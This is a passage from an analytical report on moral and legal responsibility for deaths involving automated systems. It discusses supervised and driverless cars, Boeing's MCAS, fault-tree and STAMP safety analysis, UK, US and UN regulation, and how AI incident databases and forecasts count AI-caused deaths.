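The manufacturer probably had more reason than the driver to expect a death. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has sold 200,000 of these cars and knows that each year one driver in 100,000 will be looking away when the system fails, and will kill someone. Each driver has a tiny risk of causing a death, but the company should expect two deaths a year, with about an 86% chance of at least one. Suppose too that a camera that checks the driver's eyes costs $100 per car, lasts ten years and would halve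 the deaths. Fitting it to every car would cost $20 million and save ten lives, or $2 million per life. American transport officials judge safety measures worthwhile at several times that cost per life saved.

If the company decides not to fit the camera, it is more culpable than Ann or Ben. It knew more than they did, could fix the problem cheaply, and decided calmly over months instead of in a few seconds. The total number of deaths is a less reliable guide to culpability, because a company that sold ten times as many cars would expect ten times as many deaths without treating any driver or pedestrian worse.

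The comparison with Carl is less clear. Some would say he is worse because he knowingly abandoned his only job, while others would say the company is worse because it knew many people would do the same. Both can be guilty, since one party's guilt does not cancel the other's. If the company had fitted the best available camera and explained the danger plainly, most of the blame for a death would be Carl's. A designer's knowledge of human weakness therefore makes the designer more culpable only if the designer could reasonably have done something about it.

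### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. This distinction may seem to match the pathways. In a direct AI death the machine does the harm, while in a reliance death the human supervisor only allows it by failing to step in. If so, the supervisor would have a partial defence that an ordinary driver lacks.

But suppose a man sets the cruise control of an ordinary car, folds his arms and shuts his eyes, and a minute later the car runs over a child. Nobody would say that he merely let the child die, even though he did nothing at the moment of impact. He set a dangerous object moving and was in charge of it, so his failure to brake was part of how he drove.

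The philosopher Warren Quinn described a closer case in 1989. You have taken over a train that is running under automatic control on its way to rescue five people. You see a man trapped on the track. You could brake to save him, but then the five would die, so you let the train continue. Quinn thought that this counts as doing harm, even though you did nothing, because you let the train run on out of a desire to keep it moving, and its movement contributes to the man's death. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor who sees a pedestrian and leaves the car alone because he is late. It applies less clearly to a supervisor who never sees her, though he is still in charge of a moving car.

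Suppose a robotaxi passenger looks up, sees a pedestrian and could press an emergency button, but freezes. She isn't driving and has no duty to watch the road, so her failure is much closer to letting someone die than the supervisor's is, even though their physical behaviour is exactly the same.

Some actions also count as allowing harm. If a council switches off a flashing sign it had put up to warn drivers about a dangerous bend, and a driver then crashes, the council has only withdrawn help, because the bend was dangerous before the sign went up. Uber also removed a safeguard when it turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber itself was sending the car down the road, so turning off the braking was part of doing harm. In these cases, the distinction depends on who was responsible for the danger, not on whether someone acted.

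It is even less clear that the distinction applies to machines. Eggert discusses the case in which someone could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. She suggests that the push is wrong partly because of what it shows about the person who does it. A robot has no character to reveal, so it might be permissible for a robot to push him. She worries that handing wrongful acts to machines could seem to make the acts acceptable.

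*Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) argues that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human to do. Even if this is right, programming is itself a human act, and the programmer has motives even though the machine has none. Someone who programs a robot to push a man off a bridge to save others has chosen to use his death as a means, and can be asked to justify that choice.

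### Answering for an agent's actions

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies these questions to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. Approving every action removes the benefit of having an agent, but a person who reviews only overall patterns may notice a problem too late. The paper proposes that the person in charge do much of the supervising before the agent acts.

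The user first writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what considerations should guide it, and when it must stop and ask. The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards the user inspects what it did and revises the instructions. In one example, an agent manages a research leader's appointments. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision. No single decision reveals the problem, so the research leader has to look for it and then tell the agent that students matter.

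Suppose she does all this well and the agent still causes harm that nobody could have foreseen. On the usual view she isn't responsible, because she had no chance to prevent it. Baum and his colleagues think she is still answerable, because although she had no opportunity to stop the harmful act when it happened, she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Being answerable means that the people affected can demand an explanation from her even if she did nothing wrong. She may then be able to justify what happened, by showing that it was not a fault, or excuse it, by admitting a fault for which she could not fairly be blamed. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

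The company that supplied the agent may also be responsible. Like Carl and the carmaker, she and the company can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Baum and colleagues therefore expect too many responsible people rather than too few.

This is a good answer to the moral accountability gap, because it ensures that someone owes an explanation. It doesn't close the culpability gap that troubled Sparrow, because there is still nobody to punish if the supervisor who gives the explanation was not at fault. A bereaved family may well want more than an explanation, but Baum and his colleagues accept that the culpability gap remains and treat compensation as a separate question.

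The proposal also has limits that matter for deaths caused by driverless cars. It is designed for one person in charge of one or more agents, and Baum and his colleagues say it would need further work to cover institutions in charge of agents. A robotaxi company is such an institution. They also warn that written instructions and inspections can create the appearance of control without real control. In that case, the person whose name is on the instructions could become a new moral crumple zone, especially if the public doesn't distinguish between owing an explanation and deserving blame. They think a high-risk agent shouldn't be deployed until somebody can properly oversee it.

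### Where the disagreement lies

This dispute depends first on whether a person must control the particular choice that killed someone to be responsible for the death, or whether control over the risk is enough. The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow rely on the stricter requirement, but how we treat drunk drivers supports the looser one, at least when the risk was unreasonable. Hardly any of the dispute is about how much the victim loses.

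Purves, Jenkins, Strawser and Eggert rely on a different premise, that a machine's selection of a victim is enough like a decision for the machine's lack of moral understanding to matter. Anyone who regards the machine as a tool will reject this. Someone who accepts it still has to decide how many more deaths would be acceptable to avoid leaving the selection to a machine, and none of the four would accept an unlimited number.

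For reliance deaths, the disagreement is about what we can reasonably ask of a human supervisor. An operator who fails to stay alert is at fault if ordinary people could do so with reasonable effort. Otherwise, the fault lies mainly with whoever gave the operator the job. Who is at fault therefore depends on evidence about human attention as much as on moral theory.

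## How do transport regulators allow for the human who is meant to step in?

If a regulator assumes that supervisors will stay alert when ordinary people can't, it will approve machines that are more dangerous than its assessments suggest. The added danger depends on how often the machine fails and how often the supervisor misses the failure.

### Faults and missed faults

A fault, for this purpose, is any moment when an automated system would cause an accident if nobody stepped in. In the simplest case,

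accident rate = rate of faults × probability that the human fails to catch a fault.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an older driving system has one fault every 1,000 hours and its supervisors miss 2% of them. A newer system has one fault every 10,000 hours, but its supervisors have learned to trust it and miss 30% of them.

| System | Faults per 100,000 hours | Share missed | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
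|---|---|---|---|
| Older, supervised | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Newer, supervised | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Newer, unsupervised | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The newer system has a tenth as many faults as the older one but causes 50% more accidents, 3 per 100,000 hours rather than 2. Since it has 10 faults in that time, it would be safer only if its supervisors missed fewer than 20% of them. Removing the supervisors would cause even more accidents, because even inattentive people catch 70% of the faults. To remove them without exceeding 3 accidents per 100,000 hours, the company would first have to cut faults to about one every 33,000 hours.

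A miss rate of 30% is plausible. Parasuraman's volunteers missed more than that in a simulator when the program's reliability stayed constant, though they weren't driving cars. Drivers also can't learn the danger from experience. Someone who drives for an hour a day would meet a fault in the newer system about once in 27 years, and could read messages at the wheel for a decade without anything happening.

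Supervisors can also cause accidents by stepping in when nothing is wrong, like the driver in Awad and Levine's story who swerves into a pedestrian. A fuller calculation adds these accidents to the total. If the newer system's supervisors caused 7 such accidents per 100,000 hours, supervision would not reduce the total.

### What a fault tree leaves out

Engineers extend this calculation to whole vehicles with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Where two failures must both occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

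Multiplying the car's average fault rate by the driver's average miss rate gives the right risk only if the two kinds of failure are independent. Suppose a driver misses 5% of hazards in clear weather and 50% in fog, and does a tenth of his driving in fog. His average miss rate is 9.5%. But if the car's faults all happen in fog, because fog obscures its cameras' view, he will miss half of them, and an analyst who used the average would understate the danger more than fivefold. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility concerns this kind of case, where the same conditions can impair both the car and the driver.

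A fault tree also works best when a part has broken. The autothrottle on Asiana 214 did what Boeing had designed it to do. Software doesn't wear out like a bearing, so there is often no sensible failure rate to enter. It is hard to see where in the tree an analyst would put Uber's decision to take the second employee out of the car.

In 2004 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person, a computer or an organisation, gives instructions, receives information about their effects and acts on its picture of what is going on. Accidents happen when the instructions are unsafe, often because the picture is wrong. Her method for checking a design in advance, STPA, takes each instruction and looks for four dangers:

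- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it is harmful
- it comes too early or too late
- it stops too soon or continues too long

In Tempe, the car issued its brake command too late, and the operator never braked because she believed the car was driving safely and no alert warned her otherwise. Uber's managers controlled the operator, but their information about her came from video that nobody watched. Arizona was supposed to control Uber but had asked very little of the company. A fault tree would normally cover the car and the operator, whereas an investigator using STAMP also has to examine the managers and the state, and can look for a remedy at each level.

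Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, also prefer studying the whole system to looking for a root cause. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. They describe "practical drift", in which people slowly depart from the written procedure, partly because the safety record has been good. Such drift could raise the miss rate for years without anyone deciding to allow it.

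STAMP can reveal a missing safeguard, but its weakness is that it produces no numbers. Aviation regulators need a probability to decide whether an aircraft is safe enough.

### One in a billion

Under the FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1*, the more severe a failure's effects are, the less likely the failure must be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
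|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure came from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a new design might have 100 ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and divided that rate equally among them.

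No manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check, so manufacturers rely on analysis, which includes assumptions about the crew. If a failure was easy to recognise and not too demanding to handle, FAA guidance allowed them to treat the right response as certain, which sets the miss rate in the calculation above to zero.

For MCAS, the system that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, the assumption also lowered the severity rating. Boeing expected pilots to notice an unwanted movement at once and correct it with their existing skills, so it classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. Regulators allow a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and a design that depended on a single sensor could meet that limit. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would lose control, the same failure would have been classed as catastrophic, and the single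 sensor would have been unacceptable.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined the basis for Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move on its own. It had not simulated the broken sensor that would cause the movement, so the pilots never faced the false stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that the sensor would also produce. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance permitted such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the two crews had faced several alarms at once and had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected.

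Boeing had some warning that pilots might respond too slowly. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's analysis assumed a response in about four seconds. A slide from a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, drawn from a Boeing document about MCAS, has the label "10 seconds catastrophic".

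Another slide concerns a risk assessment that the FAA made in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash. Using the same kind of calculation as the one above, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, the FAA had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The next crew known to have met the fault was on Ethiopian 302, which crashed. A single crash can't refute the 99% figure, but if one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, the estimate would rise from about 15 crashes to about 150.

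### What changed after the 737 MAX

The FAA asked an international panel of regulators to review how it had certified the aircraft. The panel's report, JATR (2019), refers to principles that put removing hazards by design first, "minimizing reliance on pilot action as primary means of risk mitigation". It also says poor communication may be part of the reason nobody dealt with the consequences when MCAS grew from a mild system into an aggressive one.

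Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions bear on the human who is meant to step in:

- When a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner, its safety assessment must consider the effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input.
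- New airliners need an alerting system that separates urgent warnings from less urgent messages.
- The FAA must approve the individual company employees who carry out certification work on its behalf.

The requirement for realistic response times addresses the mistake in the MCAS analysis. Its value depends on what counts as realistic, since a manufacturer that tests only alert, well-briefed pilots could still underestimate how long pilots take to respond. In 2022 Congress relaxed the rule on alerting systems, letting Boeing finish certifying two more versions of the MAX without one if it added other safety features, including a way to silence a false stall warning.

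In 2024 the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and reducing risks. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) deals with failures that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. The proposal for the rule covered any catastrophe that could result from one hidden failure plus one more, according to Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA*. Limiting only the average risk would not protect passengers who board while a backup is broken. If a backup is broken, unnoticed, for one millionth of the time, and the main part fails once every 1,000 hours, the average risk is one in a billion per hour, which looks acceptable. But on a flight where the backup is already broken, one fairly ordinary failure would lead to disaster.

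A supervisor who has stopped watching is much like a broken backup, because nothing seems wrong until the automation fails. The rule applies to equipment and not to people, but the same reasoning supports checking a driver's attention continuously. A camera can reveal this hidden failure by detecting when the driver looks away.

### Thirty seconds before the crash

American road regulators have no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion rule. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which still have no requirements for how well software must drive. NHTSA relies heavily on learning about crashes and then ordering recalls, so it needs to know which crashes to look at.

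NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. For a Level 2 system, which a human driver must supervise, they must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For a system designed to drive by itself, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle needs towing and many that only damage property. They must report the most serious crashes within five days.

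A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A car travelling at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver could switch the system off, drive that far by hand and then crash, and the company would still have to report it. The system also counts as engaged if it rejected an attempt to switch it on. Even if the company knows about a crash only from a newspaper or a lawsuit, it must report the crash before checking the facts.

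This broad rule makes sense for a regulator looking for defects. If the order covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, it would miss crashes in which the car handed control back one second before. But the rule also means that the reports include crashes in which the automation did nothing wrong.

On 22 August 2026, a Tesla Model Y left Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and then collided head-on with an oncoming Chevrolet, whose driver, Phillip Eastman, 68, died. The state police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA listed its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (2026), which cites the website Electrek, this means Tesla's data showed the system operating at some point in the 30 seconds before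 the crash, not necessarily when the car left the road.

That entry fits several different accidents. The system may have steered onto the grass while the driver was looking elsewhere, which would make Eastman's a reliance death. The driver may have switched the system off and then lost control, in which case it may have played no part. Or he may have grabbed the wheel because the system was drifting, and overcorrected. The report gives a speed of 37 mph, but that may be from earlier in the 30 seconds.

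Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant for that road, which are the only three items NHTSA lets companies claim as confidential. The last is especially relevant to responsibility because the jury in *Benavides* blamed Tesla partly for letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

The same problem affects two crashes in October 2025, in which a Tesla stopped on a busy freeway and another vehicle hit it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* offers two explanations. The cars may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the drivers may have stopped responding because they were ill or asleep, and the system may have stopped the cars to limit the damage.

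The number of crash reports alone doesn't show whether a system makes crashes more likely. If drivers use a system for 20% of their miles and it has no effect on safety, it will still be on in about 20% of their crashes, and a large carmaker will report many deaths. An analyst needs to know how much people use the system and on which roads, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the figures are not adjusted for mileage. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will also learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it may appear more dangerous.

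### School buses and closed freeways

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that driverless cars can still have a human who is meant to step in, although they were supposed to remove that role. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By 1 December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 20 cases that school year in which a Waymo illegally passed a bus. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the twentieth came after 17 November, when Waymo said it had finished updating its software. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

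On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

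If the car had hit a child, calling the death direct AI action would have been too simple, because a human could have kept the car where it was but gave the wrong answer. The simple calculation also leaves out this kind of accident, in which the human turns a safe stop into a dangerous movement. A remote assistant sees only what the car transmits, so a regulator would need to know how often assistants answer wrongly as well as how often the software fails. Assistants' mistakes also need different remedies from software faults, such as better video or a rule that the car stays put if its sensors contradict the answer.

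In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said its fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if the first update failed and later ones worked. NHTSA also has to find what caused the violations. This matters because new software would not necessarily have corrected the assistant's mistake.

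California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued the freeway restriction on 11 November. It bars Waymo from operating or testing cars without a driver on any freeway in the state until the company shows that its corrections work. CBS News reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained employees behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

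This returns Waymo's freeway cars to the arrangement Uber used in Tempe. It should make them safer, because a trained person will catch some faults. But the calculation applies again once a human is responsible for catching them, and a test driver may go many uneventful hours between closed construction zones. Safety therefore also depends on whether Waymo monitors its employees' attention better than Uber did.

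### New federal rules

Most recent federal steps concern cars with no supervising driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in cars that have no manual controls, while keeping the same limits on stopping distance. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a passenger might press a pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the system. Removing the pedal also takes away the passenger's chance to prevent a crash, and makes it very hard for a company to blame anybody on board. On the same day, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme in which companies would have shared more safety information about their automated cars.

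A month later NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi that does not meet parts of eight safety standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) says that the agency can use authorisations, updated as the technology matures, to control how Zoox operates. NHTSA is also paying $5 million over three years for research towards the first federal performance standards for automated driving, and it plans to ask for comments on repeatable tests of how automated cars behave. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists workshops in December and an October proposal on lighting, which includes optional cyan lamps to mark automated cars.

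None of these measures would make a Level 2 car monitor its driver's attention more closely. The federal rule most likely to prevent reliance deaths is probably a 2024 requirement for automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians, including at night. Such a system doesn't depend on the driver's attention, and it can brake when both the driver and the driver-assistance software have missed someone. Uber had switched off a system of this kind in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced that it was moving to give carmakers two more years to comply.

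### The driver or the company

In the United States, a person who uses supervised automation is still the driver. NHTSA's order describes the person's role in a Level 2 car as remaining "fully and continuously engaged". State law determines liability after a crash, and a jury may assign part of the fault to the manufacturer, but police and prosecutors will normally consider the driver first.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how each authorised self-driving car drives. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving or running a red light. That person must still insure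 the car and make sure that children wear seat belts.

The immunity mainly concerns criminal law. An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, and a bereaved family doesn't have to prove a defect in the software first. The insurer may then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

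The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review British law, studied the research on passive monitoring, and the Act's definition of self-driving follows their advice. A car that is safe only while somebody watches it does not qualify, so a company cannot gain the commercial benefits of a "self-driving" car while leaving the owner to catch its mistakes. But a Level 2 car falls outside the scheme, and its driver keeps all the usual responsibility. McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, would have had no immunity under the British Act.

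A self-driving car may still ask its user to take over, for example when it is about to leave a motorway. The user's immunity ends once they have had a reasonable time to respond. People who have been reading or watching a film will be poor at taking over, as Bainbridge warned, so the Act also requires cars to limit the danger if nobody responds. This requirement does more for safety than the threat of prosecution, which cannot make a sleeping user respond.

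One measure in the Act applies to supervised cars. It lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to market other cars in a way likely to make people think the cars can safely drive themselves. "Full Self-Driving" would be an obvious term to challenge. It is better to correct a driver's false belief before he looks away from the road than to argue about it in court.

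Most of this is not yet in operation. In 2025 the British government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027 and brought forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. On that timetable, private motorists will not receive the new immunity before late 2027.

Countries that follow United Nations vehicle regulations already have more detailed rules. UN Regulation 157 lets a car drive itself on motorways while its driver does something else. Before handing control back to the driver, the car generally has to give at least ten seconds' notice, and it must stop if the driver doesn't respond. Ten seconds is several times longer than a Level 2 driver may get to avoid a pedestrian, but far less than the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators gave themselves to get a feel for their plant.

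Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that the driver must supervise. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, give stronger warnings if the driver stays disengaged, and eventually stop. The manufacturer may not overstate what the car can do. The regulation doesn't bind the United States, which has not joined the agreement behind it.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote planned for June. It would require manufacturers to present a reasoned case that a system is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, have their safety management audited, and report how their cars perform in use. If passed in June, it would normally take effect in early 2027.

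### Paying for a death or preventing it

Regulation 171 is meant to lower the miss rate in the calculation, as is the American requirement that aircraft designers use realistic pilot response times. Emergency braking adds a second chance to catch the faults that a driver misses. The Standing General Order does neither by itself, although NHTSA can use the information it collects under the order to order a recall. A rule that the driver stays responsible changes the miss rate only if fear of punishment keeps people alert. It might persuade someone like Carl, the supervisor who watches a film, to stop watching, but it can do little for Ann, whose attention drifts even though she is trying to concentrate.

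Rules about who pays can still prevent deaths if they make the company that could fix the problem pay enough of the cost. The invented carmaker in the previous section could save ten lives over ten years by spending $20 million on driver-facing cameras. If each death led to $5 million in compensation, the cameras would prevent $50 million in claims.

| Company's share of the compensation | Claims it avoids by fitting cameras | Cost of cameras | Do the cameras pay for themselves? |
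|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | No |
| 33% | $16.5 million | $20 million | No |
| 40% | $20 million | $20 million | They break even |
| 100% | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |

A company that considered only compensation, and expected to pay the share that the Florida jury assigned to Tesla, would leave the cameras out. Punitive damages could change that decision, but few cases reach a jury and the size of the award is hard to predict. A regulator who already knows that cameras work can require them without waiting for enough families to sue. Liability is more useful when the regulator doesn't know the best remedy and the company is better placed to find it.

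The British scheme gives companies this incentive for self-driving cars, where they control almost everything that could go wrong. For supervised cars, it leaves most of the cost with drivers and their insurers, who can't redesign the car. Reliance deaths happen in supervised cars, so Britain will depend on its marketing rules and on technical standards such as Regulation 171 to prevent them.

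## Which deaths do incident databases and forecasters count as caused by AI?

NHTSA's 30-second rule determines which crashes carmakers must report, but it covers only cars. Counting or forecasting deaths from all kinds of AI requires a rule that also works for aircraft, weapons and chatbots. The rules now in use treat the causal pathway so differently that the same events can be counted as hundreds of AI-caused deaths or none.

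### Databases of incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive inspired by aviation safety. According to its website, deaths per passenger-mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry continually studies its own failures. Aviation has clear definitions, but experts still disagree about what AI is, so the database's editors work from a growing set of rules.

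*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. Editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped to produce the harm, whether anyone suffered harm or nearly did, and whether the evidence is adequate. They judge causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, which is a probabilistic version of the but-for test. The system need not be the main cause, and a failure to detect something counts as much as a harmful output.

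The database therefore applies the same criteria to incidents involving supervised cars, driverless cars and chatbots whose users have died. It includes the chatbot cases because it records public allegations, and its editors do not decide whether they are true. Under the guide, editors should write "allegedly" where a claim rests on a pending lawsuit.

The database also includes near misses, such as a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power. If MCAS counts as AI, the flight on the evening before the Lion Air crash would qualify, because its crew intervened in time. A list of deaths would leave out that flight, even though it was a warning of the crash.

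Deaths known only from statistical estimates are harder to include. Suppose a hospital's software delays treatment for thousands of patients, and researchers estimate that the delays caused 30 additional deaths but can't tell which ones. Atherton and McGregor would normally file such a study as an "issue", their term for a hazard with no identifiable event.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also uses the but-for test, though its wording sounds stricter. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require a harm to be "directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour, even if the AI was not the sole cause. They exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check and its AI had nothing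 to do with the accident. They include Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, although a human was supposed to be watching the road, so a harm can count as "directly linked" even when a human stood between the system and the victim.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a broader definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A single death makes an incident "serious". The definition covers misuse and harm to mental health, and several small incidents can add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda don't say how indirect the link between the system and the harm can be.

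Two OpenAI language models apply that definition to news stories collected by the monitor, sorting them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD does not check the stories independently. The system adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event, although another model looks for matches.

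This could distort the record of a case like the crash in Katy, Texas. A summary written in the first few days would rely on the driver's account, and the NTSB's findings from the car's data would come too late to be included. The findings might even appear as a second incident, whereas editors of the AI Incident Database would add them to the existing record.

The OECD's proposed common reporting form comes closer to separating the pathways. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item records how the AI was related to the incident, and the options include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. But another option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", groups a driver who trusted his car too much with a criminal. The system's level of autonomy,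 which would show whether a human was supposed to be supervising, is optional.

The size of each collection depends on these choices and on how its staff search. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,200 incidents since its launch in November 2020. The OECD says its system finds around ten incidents or hazards a day, though the same page elsewhere gives thirty. Even at ten a day, the system would collect about three times as many in a year as the AI Incident Database has in total. Most entries in either collection involve no death, and neither total measures how dangerous AI is.

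### Counting risks instead of events

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT, counts risks that somebody has described, whether or not they have ever hurt anyone. It collects 1,725 of them from 74 published frameworks and classifies each by entity, intent and timing, which MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines as follows.

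| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the harm? | An AI system; a human; something else, or ambiguous |
| Intent: was the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional; unintentional; not specified |
| Timing: when does it happen? | Before deployment; after deployment; not specified |

Goal-directed harm fits the labels "AI" and "intentional", and deliberate misuse fits "human" and "intentional". A reliance death is hard to classify because the system and the supervisor both contribute, but the classifier has to choose one or answer "ambiguous". Influence deaths are hard to classify for the same reason.

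MIT Sloan reported that the first edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in 2024, attributed 51% of risks to AI and 34% to humans. After a later update, the law firm Burges Salmon published a breakdown in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, with figures that add up to about 42% for AI, 40% for humans and 19% for everything else. In that breakdown, about 9% of the risks are attributed to intentional action by AI and 23% to intentional action by humans. The repository passed 1,700 risks in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025), so the shares may have changed again.

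These percentages are shares of entries in the frameworks, not shares of deaths. If ten frameworks mention rogue AI and one mentions inattentive drivers, rogue AI supplies more entries, even though only inattentive drivers have caused deaths. The fall from 51% to 42% also isn't evidence about whether AI became safer, because the researchers had added new documents.

The AI Incident Database now applies the same categories to its incidents, which shows what share of reported incidents falls into each. These shares have their own bias, since Hoffmann and Frase found in 2023 that more than 99% of the database's source reports were in English.

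### The fine print of forecasts

Forecasters also need a rule about which causal pathways count, because someone has to decide whether a forecast came true. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) put about 30 questions online to get people to commit to predictions that could turn out wrong. One question is how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within a three-day period.

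Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives his criteria. The AI must be the primary cause, and he suggests judging this by who is "legally (or morally) at fault". Deaths count if a self-driving car is at fault, or if they result from the collapse of a bridge that an AI designed and no human reviewed. But if an engineer reviews and approves the design, knowing that the AI can make mistakes, the engineer is at fault and the deaths don't count.

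Carlini's rule is clear, but it makes the count depend heavily on whether a person signed off. Bainbridge pointed out that a person cannot properly check a computer that considers more than the person can. Suppose a firm's AI produces 200 bridge designs a week and one engineer signs all of them. If a bridge collapses, the rule attributes none of the deaths to the AI, though it would have attributed all of them to the AI if the firm had dismissed the engineer. The rule therefore builds a "moral crumple zone" into the statistics, meaning that a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. In December 2025, a Manifold market put the chance of at least a thousand deaths or a billion dollars of damage from AI by 2027 at 15%, but it had only three traders, too few for the estimate to mean much.

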